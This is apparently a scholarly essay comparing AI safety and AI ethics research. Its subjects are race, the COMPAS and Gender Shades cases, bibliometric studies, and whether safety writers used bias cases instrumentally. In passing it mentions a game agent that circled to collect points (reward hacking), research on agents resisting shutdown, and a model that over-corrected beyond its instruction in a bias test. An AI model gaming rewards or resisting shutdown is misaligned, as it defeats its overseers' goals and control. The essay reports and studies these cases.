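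### Harm to people, and race

Silva and Oduro took their hypothesis from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he represented all of humanity. They predicted that safety research would leave out harm to Black people and said beforehand which results would contradict that prediction. Oduro works at Data & Society, one of the groups that wrote to Secretary Raimondo in 2024.

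In one count, 246 of 2,182 safety abstracts, or 11.3 percent, mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 percent of 4,226 ethics abstracts. The safety percentage hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, although the number of safety papers grew from 34 a year to 1,282 and overtook the number of ethics papers.

An abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk, or only "harmful content" in general, didn't count as mentioning "harm to people", so even a paper about preventing human extinction could be left out of the count. The 11.3 percent measures attention to the social harms that ethics researchers study, which is what the critics are asking about. It doesn't show that the researchers behind the other 88.7 percent had no concern for people.

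Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one was about a way to interpret image generators, with an application to bias, and the other was about what Indigenous thought could contribute to the control of AGI. None of the 2,182 abstracts named Black or African-diaspora communities.

The omission claim needs a comparison with other fields, and Silva and Oduro's figures make a rough one possible. They counted 254 papers across all ten conferences that treated race as a central or substantial topic. These are the rates per 10,000 papers:

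| Group of papers | Total papers | Focused on race | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at all ten conferences | 2,182 | 2 | 9 |
| All papers at four machine-learning conferences | 52,977 | 30 | 6 |
| All papers at three language-processing conferences | 14,605 | 85 | 58 |
| All papers at three ethics conferences | 1,708 | 139 | 814 |

Safety papers dealt with race about as rarely as machine-learning papers in general. Two papers are too few for a precise comparison, and the conference totals may be too low, because Silva and Oduro looked for race only in papers already classed as safety or ethics. But the figures suggest that safety researchers picked up the habits of the conferences where they publish. A critic can reply that safety research should be compared with ethics research, because it aims to prevent harm.

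Silva and Oduro's best evidence for the critics concerns harm caused by safety methods. They identified papers which found that toxicity filters, "detoxification" of language models and alignment training harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. All of these papers described the problem in the language of ethics. A researcher whose filter treats an ordinary dialect as abuse can't reasonably say that race is outside the subject.

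The study is also relevant to the claim about methods. Nearly 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores. Only 0.8 percent used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4 percent audited a system, as Gender Shades did. Critics therefore have some reason to complain that safety papers seldom look at what happens to people after a system is released. But most of these researchers were measuring real models, so the older complaint about imaginary robots doesn't fit them well. Deployment evidence and audits were uncommon in ethics papers too, at 4.8 percent and 4.9 percent.

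Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between harms treated as catastrophes and harms treated as bias "follows whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe the harm is. Their counts are compatible with this but don't establish it, because ordinary specialization would produce similar numbers. By their count, 37 percent of safety abstracts describe no harm to anyone, and very few discuss catastrophe.

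### How definitions change the counts

Silva and Oduro put each paper in one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. They defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. They defined safety as research on protecting "highly capable" systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. This narrow definition was modeled on companies' safety frameworks. A paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem, for example by testing a model's guardrails.

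Under such a rule, it is unsurprising that few safety papers are about race. If a safety team at an AI company studied how its chatbot stereotypes Black people, the rule would probably class the paper as ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who sorted papers by source, would class it as safety. Their safety collection seems to include a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which warns that reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalized groups. Silva and Oduro used a later paper by Weidinger and colleagues as a basis for their list of ethics topics.

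They acknowledge the circularity and say that they don't rest their argument on where race research was classed. To avoid it, they used three further measures, which they describe as independent of the label:

- **How often safety papers mention race at all.** This still depends on the label, because the rule has already moved most papers about bias out of safety before anyone counts.
- **Which vocabulary abstracts use for racial harm.** Of the 254 papers focused on race, 245 used the language of ethics and only three used the language of safety, alone or alongside that of ethics. But the model that judged the vocabulary also received the paper's class, which may have influenced it. And words like "bias" and "discrimination" count as ethics vocabulary, so it is hard to describe racial harm without using it.
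- **Where papers focused on race appear.** Ethics conferences published 55 percent of them but only 2.5 percent of all papers. This is the most convincing of the three, since nobody had to interpret an abstract to know where it was published.

Research on race is concentrated at a few conferences. This can't show what safety researchers think about race, because most researchers who publish at the other conferences work on neither safety nor ethics.

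Silva and Oduro also measured how much the definition of safety matters. They found 4,317 papers that both they and Roytburg and Miller had classified, and compared the results. The columns below are Roytburg and Miller's two main categories, and the rows show where Silva and Oduro's first screening put the same papers:

| Silva and Oduro's class | 2,091 papers in "ethics" | 1,882 papers in "safety" |
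|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 81.1% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 4.7% | 27.3% |
| Reliability and explainability | 4.5% | 31.0% |
| General machine learning | 9.6% | 32.1% |

The two studies mostly agree on what counts as ethics, but nearly three-quarters of the papers that Roytburg and Miller count as safety are classified as something else by Silva and Oduro. Roytburg and Miller's safety category is broader and includes work on making any model robust to unusual data. Silva and Oduro kept such work separate so that ordinary improvements in reliability wouldn't count as safety.

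The 9.6 percent in the top row is about 180 papers that are classified as safety in one study and ethics in the other. About 6 percent of Silva and Oduro's ethics papers focus on race. If the same were true of these 180, moving them to safety would add about eleven papers focused on race, more than the eight safety papers that now mention it at all. Race would still be a rare subject in safety research, but the figure of eight in 2,182 is clearly sensitive to how papers are classified.

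### How far to trust the labels

All three studies relied on language models for some of their judgments, so it matters how consistent those judgments were. Silva and Oduro used two DeepSeek models and repeated the classification on samples with Gemma 4, a model from another company. They reported plain agreement and also Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

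A kappa of 0 means that two raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. The models agreed 85 percent of the time both on whether an abstract mentioned social harm and on whether safety or ethics was important enough in a paper to keep it in the study. Kappa was 0.70 for social harm but only 0.46 for keeping a paper. Most papers were kept, and two raters who said yes to most of them would agree about 72 percent of the time by chance, compared with about 50 percent for social harm.

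The models agreed almost perfectly about which papers named Black communities (κ = 0.91). One of the two researchers reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original classification in 96 cases. This check can't catch mistakes that both models made, but it showed that the original classification sometimes missed abstracts that imply race without naming it, such as one that referred to "dark-skinned patients". The classification could also have missed papers that describe people by skin type, as Gender Shades does.

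The checks in the other two studies are weaker than they appear. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for agreement between two people who reviewed 120 of the filter's decisions, but that is the raw share on which they agreed (111 of 120). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to rate how seriously each paper engaged with the other field, and then rated 272 papers themselves. Their kappa with the model was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for how far a paper combined the two fields' ideas. These rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings. They call this an independent verification, but their revised ratings were not independent of the model because they had read its reasons.

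Silva and Oduro also gave their models only each paper's title and abstract. Authors use an abstract to present their main result and usually discuss earlier work in the body of the paper. A study of abstracts would miss the line of fairness references in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A safety paper could describe the COMPAS dispute on its second page and still count as not mentioning race.

### References in the full text

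The revised version of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study comes closest to measuring citation. They used a language model to check the full text of nearly every paper in their collections for any reference to the other field or its literature. It found none in about 60 percent of safety papers and 75 percent of ethics papers.

In one study, about 40 percent of safety papers referred to ethics. In Silva and Oduro's study, only 8.8 percent of safety abstracts used any ethics vocabulary. The two studies addressed different questions using different papers, so the gap doesn't directly measure what abstracts leave out, but it is large enough to suggest that they leave out a good deal.

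The 40 percent is a generous count. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defined ethics broadly enough in their instructions to the model to include privacy and transparency, so a safety paper might qualify by citing work on protecting personal data, and a single passing reference was enough. They also didn't report how often a human reader agreed with the model's answers to this question.

About 87 percent of the safety papers that referred to ethics scored low both on engaging with the field's positions and on combining its ideas with their own. Their references resemble the courtesy mentions in some of the leading safety texts. Most of the remaining papers mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without examining them, and a smaller group tried to connect the two fields' problems. Only 0.9 percent of the safety papers that referred to ethics rejected the ethics field's view of the problem, while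 5.5 percent of the ethics papers that referred to safety rejected the safety field's view.

These figures make it hard to maintain that safety researchers as a group were unaware of the ethics literature. The imbalance doesn't mean that ethics researchers were more negligent, since a study of bail decisions has little reason to cite work on AI systems that resist being shut down.

Together, the three studies show that safety and ethics researchers write mostly with people in their own field, although many have used both fields' vocabularies in their publications. They also show that research on race and discrimination is concentrated on the ethics side. None of the studies counts citations of ProPublica's investigation or Gender Shades. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's model would label a safety paper "yes" whether it discussed both cases in detail or cited a single privacy technique.

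A more direct test wouldn't be difficult, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated list of papers. Someone could search the references of the safety papers written after February 2018 for Angwin and Buolamwini, then do the same for other machine-learning papers from the same laboratories. The comparison would show whether safety researchers cited the two cases less often than their colleagues did.

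## Whether alignment writers used the bias cases for their own argument

The instrumental-use claim is that safety writers mentioned bias cases only to support an argument about something else. To make this testable, we count a text as using a case instrumentally if it uses the case to support another conclusion and doesn't discuss the people harmed or remedies.

Both conditions must be met. Chouldechova used the Broward figures while working toward a general theorem, which meets the first condition, but she also worked out how much extra punishment the errors could mean for Black defendants. A remedy here means anything that would help the people in the case or others in their position, such as a better audit, a right to an explanation or a decision not to use the system at all.

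A single sentence about remedies is enough to pass the test, so how much a text says about them also matters. The test applies to what writers wrote, not why, and someone who cares only about extinction may still give a good account of COMPAS.

### Bias as a present form of misalignment

Safety writers have a ready answer to the accusation. If alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want, a biased system is misaligned, and a writer who discusses it as such is writing about alignment itself. On this view, the defendants are among the first people hurt by misaligned software.

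People who know neither field well naturally connect AI ethics with AI safety. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites the example of Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took a year's leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

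Brian Christian connected the bias cases to alignment in his book "The Alignment Problem" (2020). His introduction discusses COMPAS alongside language software that had learned gender stereotypes and a game-playing agent that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. The first chapter covers Buolamwini's work on facial analysis. The second traces the prediction of reoffending from early parole boards in Illinois to the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, and explains the proofs that the dispute prompted. Later chapters cover how machines learn from rewards, from imitation and from what people seem to want.

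The claim that alignment writers used the bias cases only to serve their own argument is false of Christian's book. Fairness researchers are main characters in the chapters on these cases, and a reader who stopped after the second chapter would still have learned why one score can be equally reliable for two groups and yet wrongly flag more people in one of them. Christian does use the cases as a step toward the book's larger subject, which is giving machines human values. A critic could also object to the order, which puts present discrimination at the start of a story that leads to more advanced systems.

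Gabriel and Ghazavi's 2021 chapter is a harder case because it has much less room. It covers ProPublica's findings and Gender Shades in a single paragraph, together with biased language software, predictive policing and health care. The paragraph supports an argument about technology in general. Gabriel and Ghazavi begin with older examples, such as the low bridges Robert Moses built in New York, which kept buses from poorer, mostly non-white neighborhoods away from wealthier public spaces. They then use biased algorithms to show that AI, too, can fix a set of values in place, before discussing what is different about AI and eventually superintelligence.

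In the paragraph, Gabriel and Ghazavi still name women and non-white people as the groups for whom facial analysis and medical software worked badly. They explain that automated decisions about health care, education or credit can compound a disadvantage by hiding its source and making it last longer. They refer readers to fairness researchers for remedies. Elsewhere in the chapter, they recommend consulting the people a technology will affect and asking early on whether to develop it at all.

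They are less careful with the details. They cite ProPublica for biased "parole recommendations", but the Broward figures come from people the county scored before trial, not from prisoners seeking release. They blame compromised historical data, a cause ProPublica's analysis didn't test. They also leave out Northpointe's reply, so a reader would not learn that the two sides disagreed about what fairness required.

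The best evidence against the instrumental-use claim comes later in the chapter, where fairness research affects what Gabriel and Ghazavi say about alignment. They discuss letting a system infer people's values from their behavior, so that nobody has to write the values down. They argue that fairness researchers had shown this only shifts the difficulty to the data, because someone must still choose the data and justify the choice.

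Gabriel and Ghazavi's main conclusion also depends on this research. They observe that most alignment researchers picture one person instructing one machine, and they argue that a system should follow principles endorsed by the people whose lives it affects. Leike and colleagues had set aside the question of whose principles to follow three years earlier. Applying Gabriel and Ghazavi's proposal to COMPAS would give defendants a say in how the score worked, even though the county was the customer, but it wouldn't tell them which error rate to equalize. Gabriel and Ghazavi hope that inclusive discussion can help people with different moral views agree on principles, but in Broward County nearly everyone could have endorsed fairness and still disagreed about the cutoff.

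They also missed the most direct link between their two subjects. Their summary of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers four of its five problems but leaves out distributional shift, the one that Gender Shades probably illustrates. By including it, they could have shown that a standard problem in safety research was already affecting identifiable people. Instead, the chapter discusses the women whom the classifiers failed in one part and the technical research in another.

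The reply that bias is a present form of misalignment succeeds for both works, but more fully for Christian, who describes the cases in detail, than for Gabriel and Ghazavi, who mostly use their general lesson.

### Fairness research as a means to survival

Andrew Critch, who wrote the ARCHES agenda with Krueger, took a different approach in 2020. He scored areas of AI research out of ten for how much they would help humanity survive, and separately for how much a researcher would learn from them about that question. These are some of his scores:

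| Research area | Help with existential safety | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice (turning many people's preferences into one decision) | 7 | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 |
| Minimizing side effects | 4 | 4 |

Critch hoped that fairness research would make computer scientists think about values that serve a whole society, and about the society around their inventions. Arguments about fairness often lead to a more equal division of resources, which Critch hoped might keep a small group from using AI to gain too much power. Critch also hoped that technical work on fairness would show governments that their demands can be met, making the industry easier to regulate.

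None of these benefits helps someone with a mistaken risk score. In this part of the ranking, Critch neither discusses a case of discrimination nor proposes a remedy for one. If the test applied to whole fields as well as to cases, his treatment of fairness would meet both conditions. The reply about misalignment doesn't help him, because he doesn't present bias as a form of misalignment and values fairness research for what it might do about another problem.

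In his defense, he stated the standard he was using, and ranking research for one purpose doesn't mean he thought it had no other value. He was also at least as hard on his own community. He scored research on side effects, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", below research on fairness. He thought that research on learning people's preferences, a central part of alignment, was not particularly helpful to humanity's survival, and he worried that it would speed up the release of powerful systems.

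Critch also told people worried about extinction to learn about fairness. His recommended reading included "Inherent trade-offs in the fair determination of risk scores" by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which proves a result closely related to Chouldechova's, and "Fairness and abstraction in sociotechnical systems". A reader of Everitt and colleagues' references two years earlier would not have come across the COMPAS dispute, but a safety researcher who followed Critch's advice would have, so his instrumental interest in fairness worked against neglect in this case.

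A critic can still object that such interest is conditional. Critch judged that fairness was rather neglected in 2015 (a rating of 7) and much less so in 2020 (a rating of 3), and he expected the rating to fall to 2 by 2030. That gives someone who chooses research by its effect on survival a reason to work on something else, whether or not courts have stopped using biased scores. Unlike someone who cares about the defendants, that person would also lose interest in fairness on finding a better way to teach engineers about society.

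One of Critch's reasons treats fairness as a moral principle, not just a means to an end. He argued that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a chance to weigh in, and this applies the principle to the companies building advanced AI. His argument resembles Gabriel and Ghazavi's demand that the people affected by a system should have a say in it, except that here everyone is affected.

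### A language model as a risk score

Two papers from the AI company Anthropic used bias in experiments. The first, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), was presented at FAccT and included a test on the Broward data, the best-known dataset in the argument about algorithmic bias. The paper argued that the overall performance of large language models improves predictably as developers make them bigger, but that particular abilities can appear without warning, so a company may release a model without knowing some of the harmful things it can do. Its co-authors included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, the first two names on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" six years earlier.

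To illustrate the argument, they chose a task for which nobody was known to be selling language models. They used ProPublica's data, filters and measures, and turned each defendant's record into a short description of the person's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier convictions and juvenile charges. After the description came a question about whether the person would commit another crime within two years. The wording came from an earlier experiment in which people with little or no experience of criminal justice made the same predictions. Their predictions were about as inaccurate as those of COMPAS and showed a similar racial bias.

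Before each question, the model saw 50 other defendants with the correct answers, less than 1 percent of the data. The researchers then compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They ran the test once with the defendant's race in the description and once without it, on models of several sizes. The largest had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Its results can be set beside those of COMPAS:

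| | COMPAS | Model, race stated | Model, race left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 63% | 63% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 45% | 30% | Not reported |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 24% | 12.6% | Not reported |
| Reported ratio of the two rates | 1.92 | 2.21 | 1.5 |

The model, which was not built to predict crime, came within three percentage points of a commercial product when given 50 examples. The racial gap in false positives began to grow at around 12 billion parameters, so a company that tested only its smaller models could have missed it. Stating the defendant's race widened the model's gap, although it had made no significant difference to the accuracy or fairness of people's predictions in the earlier experiment.

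The figures don't fully support the paper's claim that the largest model is "even less equitable than COMPAS" when the description includes race. The model's reported false positive rates, 30 and 12.6 percent, give a ratio of about 2.4, not 2.21. Both rates are also well below those for COMPAS, and a predictor can have fewer false positives simply because it flags fewer people. If the model's accuracy was also 63 percent for Black and white defendants combined, it missed more than half of those who were arrested again, while COMPAS missed about a third.

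Flagging fewer people can by itself widen the ratio. The ratio for COMPAS rose to about three when ProPublica's reporters counted only the highest scores. The model's higher ratio may therefore reflect a stricter cutoff rather than a stronger bias. A fair comparison would have set the cutoffs so that both systems flagged the same share of defendants.

The experiment meets the first condition for instrumental use. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that they picked recidivism because the application is "so inherently questionable" that it would show their general point clearly. They wanted readers to worry about other abilities that developers had not yet discovered. In their account, both the model's bias and its ability to do the task at all mattered.

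The paper narrowly meets the second condition because it offers a remedy, though a brief one. Ganguli and colleagues agreed with critics who say that machine learning should not be used to predict reoffending, regardless of fairness, and wrote that language models should not be used for it either. They also warned that datasets like this one contain many errors and measurement biases, and that nobody should use them to draw conclusions about real courts without studying the courts. Their longer proposals are for the AI industry as a whole. One of these, giving academics and governments enough computing power to study large models, would not help defendants in Broward County.

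The result could still protect people in the defendants' position. Anyone with access to a large model can paste in a description of a defendant and ask for a prediction, without a contract or questionnaire. A clerk or probation officer could do this without telling anyone, so fairness researchers had reason to care that the answers might be biased. Other researchers have continued the comparison. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) compares the three to see which is worst at high-stakes decisions, and draws on ProPublica's account of its COMPAS analysis.

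The misalignment reply only partly succeeds here. The paper treats the bias as real and borrows its method from earlier research on COMPAS. But it uses the defendants to illustrate a point about unpredictable models, and a different task with an equally shocking result would have illustrated it just as well.

### Bias tests and obedient models

A year later, another Anthropic team tested whether a model would give less biased answers if the user simply told it to (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*). Their models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters and had been trained to act as helpful assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer.

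They used three tests. The first was the Bias Benchmark for QA, which has more than 58,000 questions, many of which don't contain enough information to answer. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. A model could get a perfect score on such questions by always declining to answer, so the benchmark pairs them with versions that supply the missing fact.

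The second test, Winogender, asks a model to fill in a pronoun in a sentence about a worker, such as a nurse. The researchers measured how closely the probability of a female pronoun followed the actual share of women in each occupation. A correlation of 1 means the model's pronouns track employment statistics perfectly, and 0 means no relation. The researchers built the third test from data that fairness researchers had used before. It asks the model whether a law school course should admit a student, and changes only the student's race.

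Each test had a version with no instruction, one that added a request to avoid bias, and one that also had the model write out how it would do so before answering. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the first and last versions compare as follows:

| Test | No instruction | Instruction and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes in unanswerable questions | Baseline bias score | 84% lower |
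| Correlation of pronouns with employment statistics | About 0.5 | About 0 |
| Admission of otherwise identical students | 3 points against Black students | 7 points in favor of Black students |

Models became able to respond to such instructions at 22 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues found reason for "cautious optimism" about training models to follow ethical principles. Their conclusion is about controlling AI, and part of their vocabulary comes from safety research, as when they describe the models as "corrigible enough" for people to steer them toward different ideas of fairness. A critic could say that the paper is really about obedience and uses bias as a convenient way to measure it.

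But the experiments were designed to reduce bias, and the instruction is a remedy anyone could try. The paper therefore fails the second condition for instrumental use, even if its authors were mainly interested in control. The misalignment reply fits the paper well, because the same result counts as progress on both problems. The main limit is that the tests use invented people and sentences. They show how a model tends to behave, but nobody lost a place at law school because of it, so the paper is only indirectly about documented harm.

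The proposed remedy has the weakness that it leaves the meaning of "unbiased" unstated. In older systems, as Ganguli and colleagues point out, someone has to define fairness in statistical terms. They instead asked the model for an unbiased answer and relied on whatever it had learned about the word. In the COMPAS dispute, writing the definitions down revealed that Northpointe and ProPublica wanted incompatible kinds of fairness. Such a conflict can go unnoticed when a model's answer depends on a definition that nobody has stated.

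In the law school test, models were instructed not to rely on race, which would have meant treating students who differed only in race identically. Instead, the largest model favored Black students by more than it had previously disfavored them. Ganguli and colleagues call this over-correction and add that it may be desirable where the aim is to make up for historical injustice and the law allows it. That may be right, but it was not what the model had been instructed to do. With somewhat less training on human feedback, the same model treated the two groups equally.

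When the researchers in the pronoun test told the model to match the employment statistics, the correlation rose close to 1. They said it was unclear whether 0 or 1 was the better target, since 0 avoids stereotypes and 1 reflects the actual workforce. An obedient model leaves that choice to whoever writes the instructions. In a court, that would be the company or the county, so the method would help defendants only if the company or county already wanted to be fair by the defendants' standard.

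Later studies differ on how far the ability extends. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) challenges the threshold of 22 billion parameters. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes from models' behavior and internal states that the models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback when correcting themselves. If that is correct, an instruction may improve benchmark answers without giving much reason to rely on it elsewhere.

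### The pause letter and "Stochastic Parrots"

The most public dispute about borrowed research concerned "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), not COMPAS or Gender Shades. In that paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major warned that large language models repeat the prejudices in their training text, and that fluent output misleads people into thinking there is a mind behind it.

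Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter opened by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, and cited "Stochastic Parrots" among its supporting research. The notes on the institute's page also cite a 2021 survey by Weidinger and colleagues of the ethical and social risks of language models. The institute evidently knew some of the literature on present harms.

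The "Stochastic Parrots" team objected to the letter in a statement that DAIR (2023) published on March 31, three days after the letter came out. They wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed the letter's useful proposals. They attributed this focus to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms, such as worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

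They also proposed their own remedies, which would require companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their products do. They wanted the people most affected to help decide, including immigrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, and workers traumatized by filtering the output of generative systems.

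The letter meets the first condition for instrumental use because it cites the paper to support a warning about more powerful systems. Whether it meets the second depends on the harm. The statement claims that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms, including synthetic media. But it also says that its authors agree with the letter's proposal to watermark such media, which they had made themselves in 2021. The letter therefore offers a remedy for synthetic media, and "none" is an exaggeration. On discrimination, the letter offers nothing to the people "Stochastic Parrots" described, so the instrumental-use claim holds there.

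The citation had another fault that the test doesn't capture. Even if citing a paper claims its support only for the sentence in question, the paper was a poor source for this one, which was about human-competitive intelligence. The paper had warned against exaggerating what such systems can do. It would have supported a claim that language models pose serious risks to society, though not for the reason the letter gave. A reader who saw only the note might think that the paper, like the letter, was a warning about powerful machines.

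The reply that bias is a present form of misalignment doesn't defend the letter, which doesn't discuss bias at all. A more careful note wouldn't have satisfied Mitchell and her co-authors either. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that the letter asserted a set of priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Her complaint was mainly about which harms came first, and the letter could have described her paper accurately without changing that order.

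## How fairness research itself has used COMPAS

Fairness researchers, like safety writers, have used the Broward County defendants to make a point about something else. Within a few years of ProPublica's investigation, they were running new algorithms on its data just to see which performed best. In 2019, Barenstein called the file perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field, and noted that its users did not appear to have checked it closely for errors. If AI ethics researchers treated the case with as much detachment as safety writers did, the complaint about detachment applies to both fields.

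### A reading of 526 papers

"The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics" is partly an audit of the critics' own field. Birhane and colleagues read the abstract, introduction and closing discussion of 526 papers from the first four years of FAccT and AIES. Two people independently coded 91 percent of the papers and almost always agreed (kappa was at least 0.91 on every measure).

They first labeled each paper concrete or abstract. A concrete paper discussed ethics in connection with an existing technology or particular people, while an abstract one relied on universal principles, thought experiments or mathematics. Only 272 papers, or 52 percent, were concrete. Birhane and colleagues then rated how each paper dealt with unequal harm:

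| Rating | How the paper treats unequal harm | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Makes it the main subject | 47 | 9% |
| Medium | Discusses it at some length | 88 | 17% |
| Weak | Mentions it, perhaps in passing | 164 | 31% |
| Agnostic | Mentions no effect on people at all | 213 | 40% |
| Inadequate | Handles it naively, or in a way that could add to it | 14 | 3% |

Only 169 papers, just under a third, named the groups harmed. Race came up in 102 papers and disability in five. But the share of papers rated medium or strong rose from 12 percent in 2018 to 37 percent in 2021.

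These totals probably make AI ethics look more detached than it was, because AIES also published safety research. For example, Everitt and colleagues cited a paper from the first AIES meeting about whether an agent will accept being shut down, and that paper could easily have counted as abstract and agnostic. FAccT is a better guide to the critics' field. A quarter of its papers mentioned no effect on people, compared with half at AIES, but 42 percent of FAccT papers were still abstract.

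The "inadequate" rating depends heavily on the raters' politics. One paper rated inadequate describes a model, built with the Los Angeles city attorney's office, that predicts who is likely to be rearrested so that social services can help them. Birhane and colleagues objected that the paper hardly considered the position of the people the model scored, and that prediction inside a racist justice system risks becoming anti-Black. Someone who thinks an offer of help is much better than jail could reasonably rate the paper higher.

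Birhane and colleagues also closely examined how papers discussed COMPAS, since ProPublica's investigation was one of the works they saw cited most often. Many papers did little more than mention the investigation or its data. They typically aimed to make predictions of reoffending fairer, and most did not discuss what "reoffending" means in a society that expects crime from some people more than others. Many also did not discuss where the data came from, or whether better prediction would leave marginalized groups worse off. One 2021 paper proposed a statistical test of whether a classifier is fair and demonstrated it on the COMPAS data. Birhane and colleagues welcomed the use of real data, but found that the paper did not discuss the institutions that produced the data.

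They don't report how many papers paid attention to the people affected. They cite fourteen papers as examples of work that refers to ProPublica and single out two for engaging more directly with oppression and power. One, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, studied whether arrests are a valid measure of violent crime across racial groups. The other described an audit toolkit designed with community organizers. The remaining twelve also include serious work, such as *Gender Shades* and a paper on defendants' right to examine the software behind DNA evidence.

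### COMPAS as a benchmark

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, explain how the Broward data became a benchmark, a standard dataset for comparing methods. Researchers who propose a new fairness algorithm have to show that it beats earlier ones, and the easiest way is to run it on the same data. Reviewers may reject a paper that skips the usual comparison. They may also ask for another experiment, sometimes with less than a week to run it, so a free dataset that already records people's race is convenient. These incentives can keep a dataset in use even when most of its users know its faults.

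The faults that Bao and colleagues describe affect every part of the file:

- **The outcome.** American courts accept few reasons for detaining people before trial, chiefly to prevent flight and violent crime. ProPublica's two-year period includes arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, when there was no longer a trial to wait for.
- **The people in the file.** Researchers can observe a new arrest only if the person was free to be arrested, so earlier decisions about whom to detain shape the data.
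- **Race.** The file treats Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity. In other criminal-justice data, officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they labeled Black.
- **Criminal history.** A former New Orleans public defender recalled that three past arrests revealed almost nothing about a Black man, because police arrested Black men constantly for trivial things. For a white man, the same record suggested real trouble.

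Unequal policing can cause a fairness algorithm to reduce fairness. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in each of two groups commit a new offense, and that a score flags half of the offenders and a fifth of everyone else. Its true false positive rate is 20 percent in both groups. Suppose also that police arrest 30 of the offenders in group A but only 10 in group B, regardless of their scores. Someone who has only arrest records will count 70 people in A as not reoffending, 17 of them flagged (24 percent), and 90 people in B, 27 of them flagged (30 percent). The score looks unfair to group B, whose offenders police arrest less often. An algorithm that equalizes the recorded rates would flag fewer people in B or more in A, making a fair score unfair. Bao and colleagues cite research showing more generally that enforcing fairness on biased outcomes can reduce real fairness.

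Some researchers also lost track of what the data meant for defendants. Because "high risk" is the positive label in the file, some experiments treated it as the result a defendant would want. One of Bao's co-authors had seen this several times when reviewing papers for leading conferences. Other researchers described "granted bail" as the good outcome, although many people who are granted bail can't pay it and stay in jail.

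Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, had already named five "traps" that researchers fall into when they abstract a system from its surroundings. The use of COMPAS at sentencing illustrates the portability trap. A company falls into the framing trap if it guarantees that its score will keep racial disparity below some level without considering that judges may follow the score only some of the time. Researchers fall into the formalism trap when they expect mathematics to capture everything that fairness means, or to settle a dispute like the one between ProPublica and Northpointe. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people around it, such as judges who start deferring to a score. The solutionism trap is never considering that the best answer may be to build nothing. Selbst and colleagues wrote as members of the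 field and thought most of its papers were excellent on their own terms, but they objected to its general method.

Bao and colleagues advised researchers to stop using criminal-justice data as generic examples. They recommended that researchers continue studying criminal justice, but work with people who study courts and police. They argued that if reviewers merely expect some real data, a well-designed simulation would be better than COMPAS.

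### Whether the practice changed

The criticism was prominent. Bao and colleagues gave an oral presentation of their paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, repeated their advice the following year. It credited COMPAS with drawing attention to fairness but found several limitations in continuing to use it as an all-purpose benchmark.

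Researchers kept using the data, sometimes while acknowledging its faults. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism but still reports results on COMPAS because it improves on a method that earlier researchers had tested on that data. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) lists the dataset's faults and says it uses the data "only to support comparison against previous works". Bao and colleagues' account of the incentives predicts this pattern. Each new comparison also gives the next researcher another reason to include COMPAS.

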